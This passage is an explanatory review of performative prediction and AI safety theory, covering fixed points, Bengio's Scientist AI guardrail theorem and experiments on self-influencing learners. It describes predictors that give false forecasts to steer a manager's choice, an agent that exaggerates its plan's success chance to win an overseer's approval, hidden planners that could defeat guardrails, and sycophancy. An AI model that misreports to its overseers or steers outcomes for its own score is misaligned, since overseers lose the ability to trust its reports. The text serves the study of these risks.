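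A model that accounted for its own influence on outcomes could reach the fixed point without retraining. It would have to find a prediction that matched its estimate of what would happen after it made that prediction. If the model only adjusts its prediction to match that estimate, and does not choose the prediction for its effect on the estimate, it can settle only on a fixed point.

Other training methods restore the incentive. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a system tries various predictions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well, whatever the reason. Methods that learn the expected score of each prediction and choose the one with the highest have the same effect. Engineers can also restore the incentive by deploying several models and keeping the one with the lowest loss on the outcomes it helped to produce. Researchers have built experiments to test whether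 learners use this opportunity to shift their own data.

The strength of the incentive depends on how the outcome responds to the forecast. In the toy example, the manipulative report improves the expected score by only 0.001. Engineers would need about 150,000 forecasts from each of two models for that difference to reach two standard errors. With the stronger response of 0.075 + 0.8p, a few dozen forecasts would be enough.

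In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) adds two ways the incentive might enter through the model itself. The model might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn from historical data and then generalise to influencing outcomes once it recognises that it can, which Langosco also fears.

### Choosing among several fixed points

A predictor that always reports fixed points can still have a great deal of influence if there are several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, and the chance of a run is

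f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Each of these forecasts is accurate once the newspaper has published it, so each has zero excess loss. The limits on influence that follow from small excess loss therefore do not constrain the choice among them, although that choice can decide whether the bank survives.

| Forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score | Slope of f | Effect of repeated retraining |
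|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.40 | Nearby forecasts move towards it |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 1.23 | Nearby forecasts move away from it |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 | Nearby forecasts move towards it |

The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score. Under repeated retraining, the first forecast determines which one the predictor reaches. A first forecast of 59% makes the chance of a run 58.8%, so the next forecast is slightly lower, and after about 25 rounds the forecast is close to 10%. A first forecast of 61% leads to about 90% instead. A residual bias of two percentage points, from an ordinary cause such as scarce data or early stopping, can therefore change the eventual chance of a run by 80 points.

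Such a choice has large consequences but need not serve a goal. It is arbitrary if it follows from the random starting point, the order of the training data or the wording of the question. Even a consistent choice can be arbitrary. A model trained mostly on calm years would start with low forecasts for every bank and settle at 10% each time. It would seem to have the goal of protecting the banks, but a model trained on crisis years would settle at 90% for the same banks.

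The choice would be goal-directed if it depended on the consequences instead. Suppose a predictor settled on 90% for the rivals of one bank and 10% for that bank, and reversed its forecasts when an investigator changed which bank stood to gain. Neither the training data nor the starting points would explain this pattern, but a goal of helping that bank would. The test is the same as moving the cheese to see whether the mouse turns towards it. The investigator could not detect the goal from any single forecast, because each one would be accurate.

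A predictor that optimises its score has a third kind of reason to choose one fixed point over another, which is that they can score differently. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others never has the best score, so for a yes/no event the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. Under the Brier score, it is the one furthest from 50%. If the fixed points were 10% and 85%, for example, 10% would score better.

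In the bank example, the two outer fixed points have the same expected score, but a predictor that fully optimised its score would choose neither. It would report 100%, which makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054 (lower is better). The best report at the other end is about 3%, which scores 0.078. Optimising predictive accuracy would therefore make a bank run very likely, even though the scoring rule treats runs and calm alike.

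A scoring rule can be strictly proper and still favour one outcome directly. If a designer subtracts one point from the loss whenever a run occurs, the rule remains strictly proper, because in ordinary forecasting no report can affect whether the predictor gets this bonus. Once reports influence outcomes, the bonus rewards the predictor for causing runs.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

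Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many infections, and the distancing always prevents them. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and many infections occur.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response to the forecast. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides, as long as it influences infections only through the decision about distancing. If it also frightens people into staying at home, it changes the infection numbers it predicts for each decision. When researchers know only which variables can affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed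 to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response.

An accurate forecast may then exist, but a predictor can still score better by giving a different one. In an example that goes back to Othman and Sandholm (2010), one project succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a manager chooses the project with the higher forecast. An honest predictor leads the manager to the better project and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the predictor lowers its forecast for the better project to 20%, the manager chooses the other one. That project's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score improves to 0.19. The manager never tries the better project, so the false forecast goes undetected.

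Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this in general. Suppose people choose the uncertain project whenever the forecasts are correct, but choose the predictable one if the predictor gives that project a 26% chance of success instead of the correct 25%. The false forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.1876, against 0.25 for the correct forecasts, and lower is better. If people may respond to forecasts in any way, some response rewards a false forecast like this under the Brier score, log loss and most other rules. The forecast with the best expected score can then be wrong even about the project people choose.

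Their first remedy applies when the user picks the action with the best forecast. The predictor's reward is the user's benefit plus a bonus for accuracy, which must be too small to outweigh the loss from a worse action. If a success is worth one point and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), honest forecasts earn 0.65 on average, and the lie about the better project earns 0.41. This restores honesty about the chosen action by giving the predictor the user's goal, so it suits users who can state that goal precisely and don't need a predictor without goals.

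Their second remedy removes the reward for making the world predictable. It scores the predictor on an estimate of its excess loss alone. For the Brier score, if an event happens in a share s of n cases with the same forecast p, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in s, so the estimate is right on average. In the toy example, the expected penalty is then (p − f(p))², which is zero only at the honest forecast of 0.375.

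This remedy needs at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecast, so it cannot score a warning about a single bank. It also gives all three fixed points in the bank example an expected penalty of zero. It would stop a predictor from choosing among them to improve its score, but something else would still have to determine its choice.

For conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues show that a single round of retraining can be enough, provided that the forecasts affect outcomes only through the action, the model can represent the true probabilities, and people take each action at least some of the time. The chance of success given an action then stays the same whatever the model forecasts.

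### Predictors that compete

Hudson keeps the forecasts conditional but uses at least two predictors. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. Steering the user towards an easy prediction raises every predictor's score equally, so it doesn't increase any predictor's reward.

Suppose two predictors both give the better project in the earlier example a 20% chance. The manager chooses the other project, and each predictor's reward is zero. If one predictor honestly says 50% instead, and the manager goes by the more favourable forecast for each project, the manager switches to the better one. The honest predictor then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the other 0.34, so the honest predictor's expected reward is the difference, 0.09 points. Hudson proves that with this decision rule, in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and the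 forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this.

The proof assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities. Real predictors make errors, and two copies of one model may make the same ones. The rule also gives predictors only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the user does not take, unless the user sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options.

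Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately included the effect of each prediction on the user's choice. Without competition, models became more accurate about the actions the user chose. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the user's benefit stopped growing. When models competed under zero-sum scores, both accuracy and benefit kept improving.

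In another test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training them against identical copies of themselves reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the effect of predictions from the training signal. Training with two differing predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further. The experiment shows that the incentive can produce manipulation and that competition can reverse it, but Hudson deliberately built the incentive into the training.

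### A reporter who wants approval

In all these examples, the predictor's incentive to influence outcomes comes from its accuracy score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a predictor that also has an outside incentive. An AI agent reports the chance that its plan will succeed, and its overseer uses the report to decide whether to let it act. The agent's reward is its accuracy score plus a bonus if the overseer approves the plan.

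Suppose the overseer wants to approve plans with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the Brier scale. Since 0.3² = 0.09, the agent will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get approval. If the overseer approves every report of 40% or more, agents whose plans have as little as a 10% chance will report 40%. The overseer can correct for this by requiring a report of at least 70%. Agents whose plans have a chance between 40% and 70% will then report 70%, and all others will report truthfully. The overseer approves exactly the right plans, but anyone who treats a report of 70% as the plan's actual chance of success will be too optimistic.

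If the chance of approval instead equalled the reported probability, every agent with room to do so would exaggerate by the same 4.5 points, and the overseer could subtract that amount to recover the truth. But such a gradual rule would often approve bad plans and reject good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule separating good plans from bad perfectly makes some agents misreport, whichever strictly proper score they face. Under such a rule, the chance of approval must rise steeply, though it need not jump at a single cut-off. In this example, it could rise in a straight line from zero at a reported probability of 55% to 100% at 70%, but any gentler slope would fail to separate the plans perfectly.

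In their original abstract, from May 2026, Lovén and Tarkoma wrote that sharp thresholds preserve calibration. In the revised paper, they claim only that the thresholds preserve the right decisions.

Like the expert in Jain and Perchet's model of persuasion, this agent wants something other than accuracy from the start, and the theorem does not explain where that interest comes from. Log loss on fixed text does not reward approval, so the result applies to a base model only if the model has acquired an interest in approval some other way. It applies more directly to an agent whose post-training rewards both calibrated confidence and completed tasks, if the agent needs its overseer to approve a plan before it can complete the task.

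## The argument that harmful error patterns are rare

A predictor with a small excess loss could still make errors that do great harm, but far more of the errors it could make would do none. Bengio and colleagues build a safety argument on this difference. They accept that training will stop short of the best possible predictor, and try to show that it will hardly ever produce one whose errors combine to cause serious harm. The proof of their theorem takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not select for them.

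### The Scientist AI

The predictor is the core of the Scientist AI, a planned system that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A user asks how likely one statement is, given another, and the predictor returns a probability.

The design's target is the Bayesian posterior, a weighted average of many hypotheses' answers. This resembles Solomonoff induction, except that the hypotheses are causal models of the world and the dataset is fixed. Simpler models start with more weight. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. The design calls for a training loss that is zero only if the network matches the posterior on every query. Errors are therefore judged against the posterior instead of the true probabilities, although the posterior can be wrong about the world if the data are thin or misleading.

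The dataset uses the contextualisation that Fornasiere and colleagues describe, so only proved theorems, program outputs and direct measurements appear as facts, and everything else appears as a claim by a source. Having to estimate whether each claim is true gives the predictor practice at judging facts on subjects such as politics, where the data contain many claims and few verified answers. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it internally believes.)

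The same predictor also serves as a guardrail for its own answers. The surrounding software uses it to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it stays silent. The software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. For example, with α = 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds would rise by 0.70. If several forecasts would be fixed points, the software selects one using rules that people can inspect.

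### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence invariance requires that training never favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause, though training may penalise a wrong forecast of those effects. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing among deployed versions by their later accuracy. Engineers may still add events that happen after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, so the rule permits the kind of repeated retraining that moved the bank-run forecast to 10% or 90%, because that process rewards neither result.

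Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version that uses symmetry. A shuffle σ rearranges the possible futures but leaves the past and every starting probability unchanged. Swapping heads and tails for all future coin tosses is one example. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every query,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Let σQ be the predictor that answers each query as Q would answer the shuffled query. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as Q into Q′. The posterior satisfies the condition for predictors, but trained predictors generally will not, because their errors are asymmetric. The design therefore requires only the training process to be invariant.

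A random walk illustrates what the condition for predictors excludes. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The system publishes a probability that the next step will be up, and any published value between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number with forecasts in that range and always be correct. The table gives the predictor's forecasts under three ways of steering.

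| Current number | Steer towards 10 | Steer towards 0 | Steer towards 10 or −10, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Consequence-invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

Up and down are mirror images here, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at any number and its negative, such as 5 and −5, must add up to 100%. This rules out steering towards 10 from every position, but allows steering towards zero, which would keep the number within two steps of zero about 93% of the time in the long run.

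The condition is stricter when more outcomes are interchangeable. In a second example, the number moves around a ring, and a random shift after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. The positions are therefore interchangeable, and an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

Invariant training is a weaker guarantee than an invariant predictor. If initialisation and training are both symmetric between up and down, they will produce a predictor that steers towards 10 exactly as often as one that steers towards −10. Each can therefore appear in at most half of training runs, but the symmetry doesn't set a tighter limit. With 1,000 interchangeable targets, a predictor that steers towards any particular one could appear in at most one run in 1,000.

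Many harmful goals concern outcomes with no obvious symmetric counterpart. For example, two banks have different histories and different chances of failing, so a shuffle cannot simply exchange them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist and can be put into words, and they leave that analysis to later work.

### The theorem

A predictor counts as dangerous with respect to a given harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. Both probabilities of the harm, with and without the predictor's answers, come from the posterior, so a predictor counts as dangerous only if the evidence in the dataset points to the danger.

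Next, sort all predictors into narrow bands by their loss. In each band, some share of randomly initialised networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share in any band. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

This holds because, in any band, the dangerous share during training is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

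If at most one network in a billion in each band were dangerous, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This limit holds even though training moves nearly all networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, because R_shell already refers to the worst band.

Some finite C_bad almost always exists, so the assumption means little unless C_bad is small. Suppose one network in a billion was dangerous in a certain band at the start, and training raised that share to half. C_bad would be 500 million, and the theorem would correctly give an upper limit of 50%. The role of consequence-invariance is to make a small C_bad plausible, and the proof does not use it.

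### How rare dangerous predictors are

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with a mental-health chatbot whose replies go out only if the predictor judges them safe. Severe harm to many users would probably take a long series of bad replies. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, the predictor would have to make 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, since R_shell is the share of predictors that actually make the whole pattern of errors.

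In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and winning takes 100 such moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 10^−200. But we can infer little from such numbers about what training will produce. A network trained to predict the moves of strong players repeatedly chooses good moves, because the same learned skills produce all of them. Every capable predictor is improbable before training. The chance of guessing 10,000 yes/no answers correctly is about 10^−3,010, yet training regularly finds networks that fit that many examples.

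The loss bands partly address this objection. They compare dangerous predictors with others that have the same loss, so the improbability of being accurate cancels out, leaving the share of accurate predictors that are also dangerous. Independence is least plausible among accurate predictors, because their accuracy comes from mechanisms that affect many answers at once.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each of the d queries it can answer, of which m are critical to the harm. If every direction of the arrow is equally likely, the critical queries account on average for a fraction m/d of the total squared error. For any larger fraction v, the share of predictors in which they account for at least v is at most

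exp[−(d/2) × KL],

where KL is the divergence between the two-outcome distributions (v, 1 − v) and (m/d, 1 − m/d). With a million queries, 10,000 of them critical, the average fraction is 1%. If the harm requires 2%, at most one predictor in about 10^850 qualifies.

This result depends heavily on the errors being free to vary separately. Suppose instead that the million answers fall into 100 blocks of 10,000, that all the errors in a block rise and fall together, and that one block contains all the critical queries. The space then has only 100 dimensions, and about 16% of predictors qualify. Bengio and colleagues note that the protection can fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary easily without changing its loss.

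### One cause for many errors

Many harmful errors can share one very simple cause. The guardrail in the theorem compares the chance of harm with and without an answer, so it never withholds an answer if the predictor gives the same estimate in both cases. A newly initialised network comes close to this because its outputs hardly depend on its input. A guardrail using such a network to check an untrusted chatbot would let nearly every reply through, and the 10,000 errors would all have the same cause. Dangerous predictors could then be common in the high-loss bands where training starts, which would make R_shell large.

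Bengio and colleagues suggest that initial outputs near 50% make false reassurance less likely. That would hold for a guardrail that blocks anything with a high predicted risk. If an untrained network predicted a 50% risk for everything, the guardrail would block everything, so adding such a rule would remove this problem for untrained networks.

A partly trained network could have a milder form of the same fault. If its log-odds were half as large as they should be, it would report a rise of 0.70 as 0.35, and a guardrail with α = 0.5 would release the answer. Training methods that leave a predictor underconfident also tend to shrink its log-odds. All these errors would weaken the guardrail, though they would serve no goal.

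The more worrying common cause is an inner optimiser, a hidden planner like the one Langosco describes in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. It could work out which answer to each query would serve its goal, and the errors would fit together because one computation produced them all. Langosco expects planners among the best predictors because planning works across many kinds of problem, while rules of thumb do not. If so, the share of dangerous predictors could be higher in low-loss bands.

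Another way to estimate rarity is to count the extra bits of information an accurate predictor would need to become dangerous. In the earlier example, an imitator that predicts people well and then switches to pursuing a reward was assumed to need 30 extra bits. The dangerous share would then be about one in a billion, not one in 10^20,000, and the theorem would be useful only if training raised that share by far less than a factor of a billion.

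Researchers have disputed this kind of counting argument when others used it to argue that AI is dangerous. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against the claim that training will probably produce scheming systems because most possible goals would lead to scheming. It argues that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise, since there are more ways to memorise data than to learn the pattern behind it. The essay traces the mistake to giving every possibility the same probability.

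A reply to the essay defends counting but argues for counting programs instead of functions. A huge number of programs implement any simple function, because a programmer can keep adding irrelevant parts to the shortest one without changing what it does. Simple functions can therefore be common among programs even though they are rare among functions. By this reasoning, R_shell should come from counting networks, whereas the chatbot illustration and the geometric argument count patterns of answers. The appendix includes a correction factor for the difference, but nobody has measured that factor.

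### Whether training would find them

Bengio and colleagues give a plausible reason for the second assumption. Nothing in the training signal identifies dangerous predictors, so training can favour them only if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. They expect any such correlation to be limited.

The correlation is strong in the Go example because predicting good moves takes the same skills as playing them, so training on experts' moves produces strong players even though nothing rewards winning. Accurate prediction and harmful error have no such direct connection, since every harmful error makes the predictions worse. They could be connected indirectly if the best predictors contained planners and planners sometimes acquired goals of their own.

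How small C_bad must be depends on how concentrated the harmful errors are. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the factor by which training raises the dangerous share to be on the order of the number of critical errors. In the geometric example, with 10,000 critical errors and a required fraction of 2%, the rarity is about e^−1,957. Training would cancel this rarity if it made each critical error just 22% more likely and these effects multiplied. If the critical errors instead had to make up half of the total error, the rarity would be about e^−807,000, and no plausible effect of training could cancel it.

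The required fraction should rise as training proceeds, because the critical errors must stay large enough to make the guardrail fail while the rest of the predictor improves. This supports the safety argument most in the lowest-loss bands. Nobody knows what the fraction would be for a real system.

In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the guarantee covers anything that a randomly initialised network could not do except by incredible luck. This is true only if C_bad is small, because training can give a network abilities that a random network lacks, such as writing a sentence.

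He also said that injecting noise into training helps secure the guarantee, but the paper more cautiously says that the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

### Replies to the inner-optimiser objection

Bengio and colleagues' first reply to the concern about inner optimisers is that the theorem covers harmful errors whatever causes them. A hidden planner can do harm only through its answers, so a network that contains one already counts as dangerous if its answers would lead to the harm. This is correct, but it shows only that R_shell and C_bad must include such networks, not that either number stays small when they do.

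They also require the predictor to keep no memory between queries, so that it cannot carry out plans that depend on remembering what has already happened. A planner could still give coordinated answers, because the same weights compute every answer and could apply the same policy each time.

Another safeguard is the Explainer, a second model that proposes statements which might explain the data or support an answer. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training penalises answers that do not fit the explanation. A hidden planner would have to either appear in the explanations, where auditors could find it, or give answers that conflict with the explanations and are penalised. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network may have beliefs it cannot put into words, so they consider the problem of eliciting latent knowledge only partly solved.

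The remaining reply is that training penalises the false safety judgements themselves. Rare errors add little to the average loss, so the design requires a fixed minimum share of training queries to be about harm. This increases the penalty for each such error, but the errors that matter most may still be too rare in training for the penalty to remove them.

### Criticism of the earlier proposal

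Published criticism has mostly concerned the 2025 proposal, which contained no equations. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic argued that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. A classifier that rates chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. The same would be true of the Scientist AI if people always took the action it rated safest or most effective. Its ratings would still not serve a goal of its own as long as they matched the posterior.

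The critic also pointed out that several models of the world may fit all the data and still differ on everything else. A very capable system might choose among them without anyone being able to tell. The 2026 paper gives a partial answer, which is that the target is the average over all such models, so favouring one of them is an error. But no observation in the dataset would expose this error, because the models differ only in what the data leave open. Training would have to detect it from the starting weights alone.

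A defender of the proposal replied that training is more likely to produce an agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the more of the world lies between the system and those outcomes. Training a predictor on fixed data carries low risk on all three counts. Another participant answered that if this kind of training needs more computing power to reach a given ability, the extra power could bring some agency back. The defender's point supports a smaller C_bad for the Scientist AI than for a system trained by reinforcement learning, but it does not establish how small.

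### Harms outside the theorem

The argument from rarity is strong only for harms that require many errors. If three errors are enough and each occurs in 1% of predictors independently, one predictor in a million makes all three, and a C_bad of 1,000 would raise the limit to 0.1%. The argument offers almost no assurance against a single wrong answer at a decisive moment. Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict it to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, unless the mistake is very large.

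They also leave out deliberate misuse, data tampering, and the safety of agents that engineers build on top of the predictor. If nothing in the data indicates that a chemical is toxic, even a predictor with the exact posterior would recommend it without any intent to harm, and the theorem would not cover the resulting deaths. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

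Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly could cause harm through many small steps. Suppose the guardrail allowed answers that each raised the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.01. If the effects added up, 1,000 such answers could raise the chance from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the posterior is safe over the whole period of use, and say that designers must check this for each deployment.

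### How to test the assumptions

Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues propose a test of the first assumption. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous networks, especially the groups with losses at which training usually ends. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the assumption that R_shell is small.

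Finding no dangerous networks would prove much less. If researchers tested 300 independently trained networks and all were safe, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such networks are dangerous. Training even 300 large models would be extremely expensive, and researchers could miss a network that is dangerous only on rare queries.

Measuring R_shell separately is harder still, because it concerns random networks with a low loss, and random sampling almost never produces a capable network. One option is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the training steps so that the network moves among low-loss parameter settings roughly in proportion to how common they are. For C_bad, researchers could compare networks with the same loss and check whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that influence training predict which networks are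 dangerous. If these quantities predict it well, training could be favouring the dangerous ones.

LawZero's first experiments will test whether its models become more honest without losing capability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the organisation plans to train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch, and to fine-tune larger existing models with the new objective and data format. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but Bengio said it loses the mathematical guarantee, because the argument depends on a random starting point. An existing language model may already have acquired goals from the text it imitates or from its post-training.

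## Experiments that look for goal-directed bias in predictors

The test that Bengio and colleagues propose would search many trained networks for dangerous ones. Existing experiments are narrower. They test whether learners steer their own future data, whether language models plan ahead, and whether the models' answers or forecasts lean in one direction. Such a lean does not by itself show that a predictor has a goal, because its training text may lean the same way.

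### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues calculate how much the assumption of a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. Suppose a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese, an investigator would:

1. Find the most random behaviour for each success rate the mouse could have. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and a level of skill.
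2. Pick the success rate that best predicts the mouse's actual moves. Here it is 80%, with a log loss of 0.50 nats.
3. Subtract this loss from the 0.69 nats that a coin flip would score.

The mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away, since its moves depend on the cheese just as strongly. A mouse that moved at random would score zero. An investigator who does not know the goal can take the highest score across a set of candidate goals.

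*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that scores for goal-directedness depend on how the investigator models the situation. If a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the black hole. The mouse's moves may also fit several goals equally well, such as eating this cheese, eating any cheese or avoiding hunger. When two mice react to each other, calculating the score can become intractable. These are good reasons to distrust a single overall score for a language model. They matter less if researchers name a goal in advance and test whether the model's behaviour changes when that goal would require it to.

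For predictors, the coin-flip baseline is also a problem. Suppose a program moves the mouse by sampling from a language model, and the model learned from records of people who went towards the cheese 80% of the time. An exact model would score 0.19 nats just for reproducing their habits. With the true probabilities as the baseline, the exact model would score zero, and a model that went towards the cheese 90% of the time would score 0.037 nats. Only the score against the true probabilities would measure goal-directed bias in the sense used here.

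### Learners that shift their own data

In theory, ordinary training ignores the effects of a prediction, but choosing among deployed models by their later accuracy rewards those effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a very small predictor that outputs two numbers at each step. Both targets vary around zero and the loss is squared error, so the best prediction is zero for both. However, if the prediction for one target exceeds 0.5, the other target stops varying at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss at the current step but makes the next step easier to predict.

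Predictors trained by gradient descent alone almost never used this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often gave the false prediction, even though the loss function had not changed. More frequent replacement also made the trick more common.

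In a second test, which used reinforcement learning, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The training method counts only the current reward, so the agent should never cooperate. Agents trained in the ordinary way seldom did, but many of those trained with the outer loop learned to. This happened even when the outer loop evaluated agents on only one step at a time. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher current rewards. Q-learning, a standard method, led to the same failure without an outer loop. In three of five runs, its agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

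The prediction test is clear evidence of a departure from accuracy because the predictor has no text to imitate, the true average is known, and the error makes the world more predictable. But Krueger and colleagues deliberately made this strategy easy to find, with only two numbers to learn.

Their third experiment was closer to a real product. A small network predicted which type of news article a simulated user would click, and put that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Adding the outer loop made the network accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks with accuracy above 60%, so less accurate networks did not seem to exploit their influence on users.

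They tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes the next step easier benefits another learner instead of itself. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its ordinary level, although cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. Context swapping did not work well in the news experiment.

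A base model trained once on fixed text has no such outer loop, and consequence invariance would forbid engineers to add one.

### Preparing for later tokens

Some of what a language model computes at one token helps it predict later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. The model may compute things it does not need yet (pre-caching), or the computation that helps most with the current token may also happen to be useful later (breadcrumbs).

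To separate the two, they trained some models without letting the loss on later tokens affect the computation at earlier ones. In an artificial task, a model received a stream of random numbers and sometimes had to multiply each of ten earlier inputs by ten and add up the sines of the results. With ordinary training, the model learned to compute each sine as the number arrived, even when only 1% of steps required the sum. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model trained without the signal from later steps and 1.26 for always answering zero.

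On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens.

| Version | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| No training signal from later tokens | 3.40 |
| No access to the work done on earlier tokens | 5.33 |
| Works only on the current token, using an ordinary model's work on earlier ones | 3.26 |

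Most of the benefit from earlier computation therefore came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models (up to 2.8 billion parameters). *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models plan mainly for the next few tokens, and further ahead when a task requires it.

In this kind of planning, the loss on later tokens shapes internal computation that the model reuses. This differs from choosing outputs for their effects. As porby pointed out, the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so a false probability can never make the rest of the text easier to predict.

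Preparation can still reduce accuracy by using up capacity. The last row of the table suggests that ordinary GPT-2 lost about 0.02 nats per token this way. Nothing in the training signal directs this loss towards any particular outcome.

If base models steered their text towards easy continuations, we would expect the text to become more predictable as it went on. Cao and colleagues found that its entropy rose instead. This is only indirect evidence against steering, because accumulating errors could hide a weak tendency to steer. Reinforcement learning on whole responses removes the protection, because the tokens a model writes then affect its later reward.

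### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, can appear before post-training, which people often blame for it. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) tested for it before and after training on human ratings. They took questions on politics, philosophy and language research from existing surveys, and began each one with a short, model-written biography of a user who held a certain view. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, favoured the user's view on more than 90% of the philosophy and research questions. The results were similar without any training on ratings.

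Perez and colleagues suggest that the base model learned to favor the user's view from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. If so, favoring that view could be accurate prediction. Their count can't show whether it is, because it records only which answer the model rates as more likely. A model that gave the user's view a 60% chance every time would be counted as agreeing 100% of the time, even though 60% might be the correct probability.

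Other base models behaved differently. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist put the research questions to OpenAI's models. Two of the base models agreed with the user about 53% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Counting the likelier answer instead of averaging the probabilities made little difference, so the counting method does not explain why these results differ from the earlier ones.

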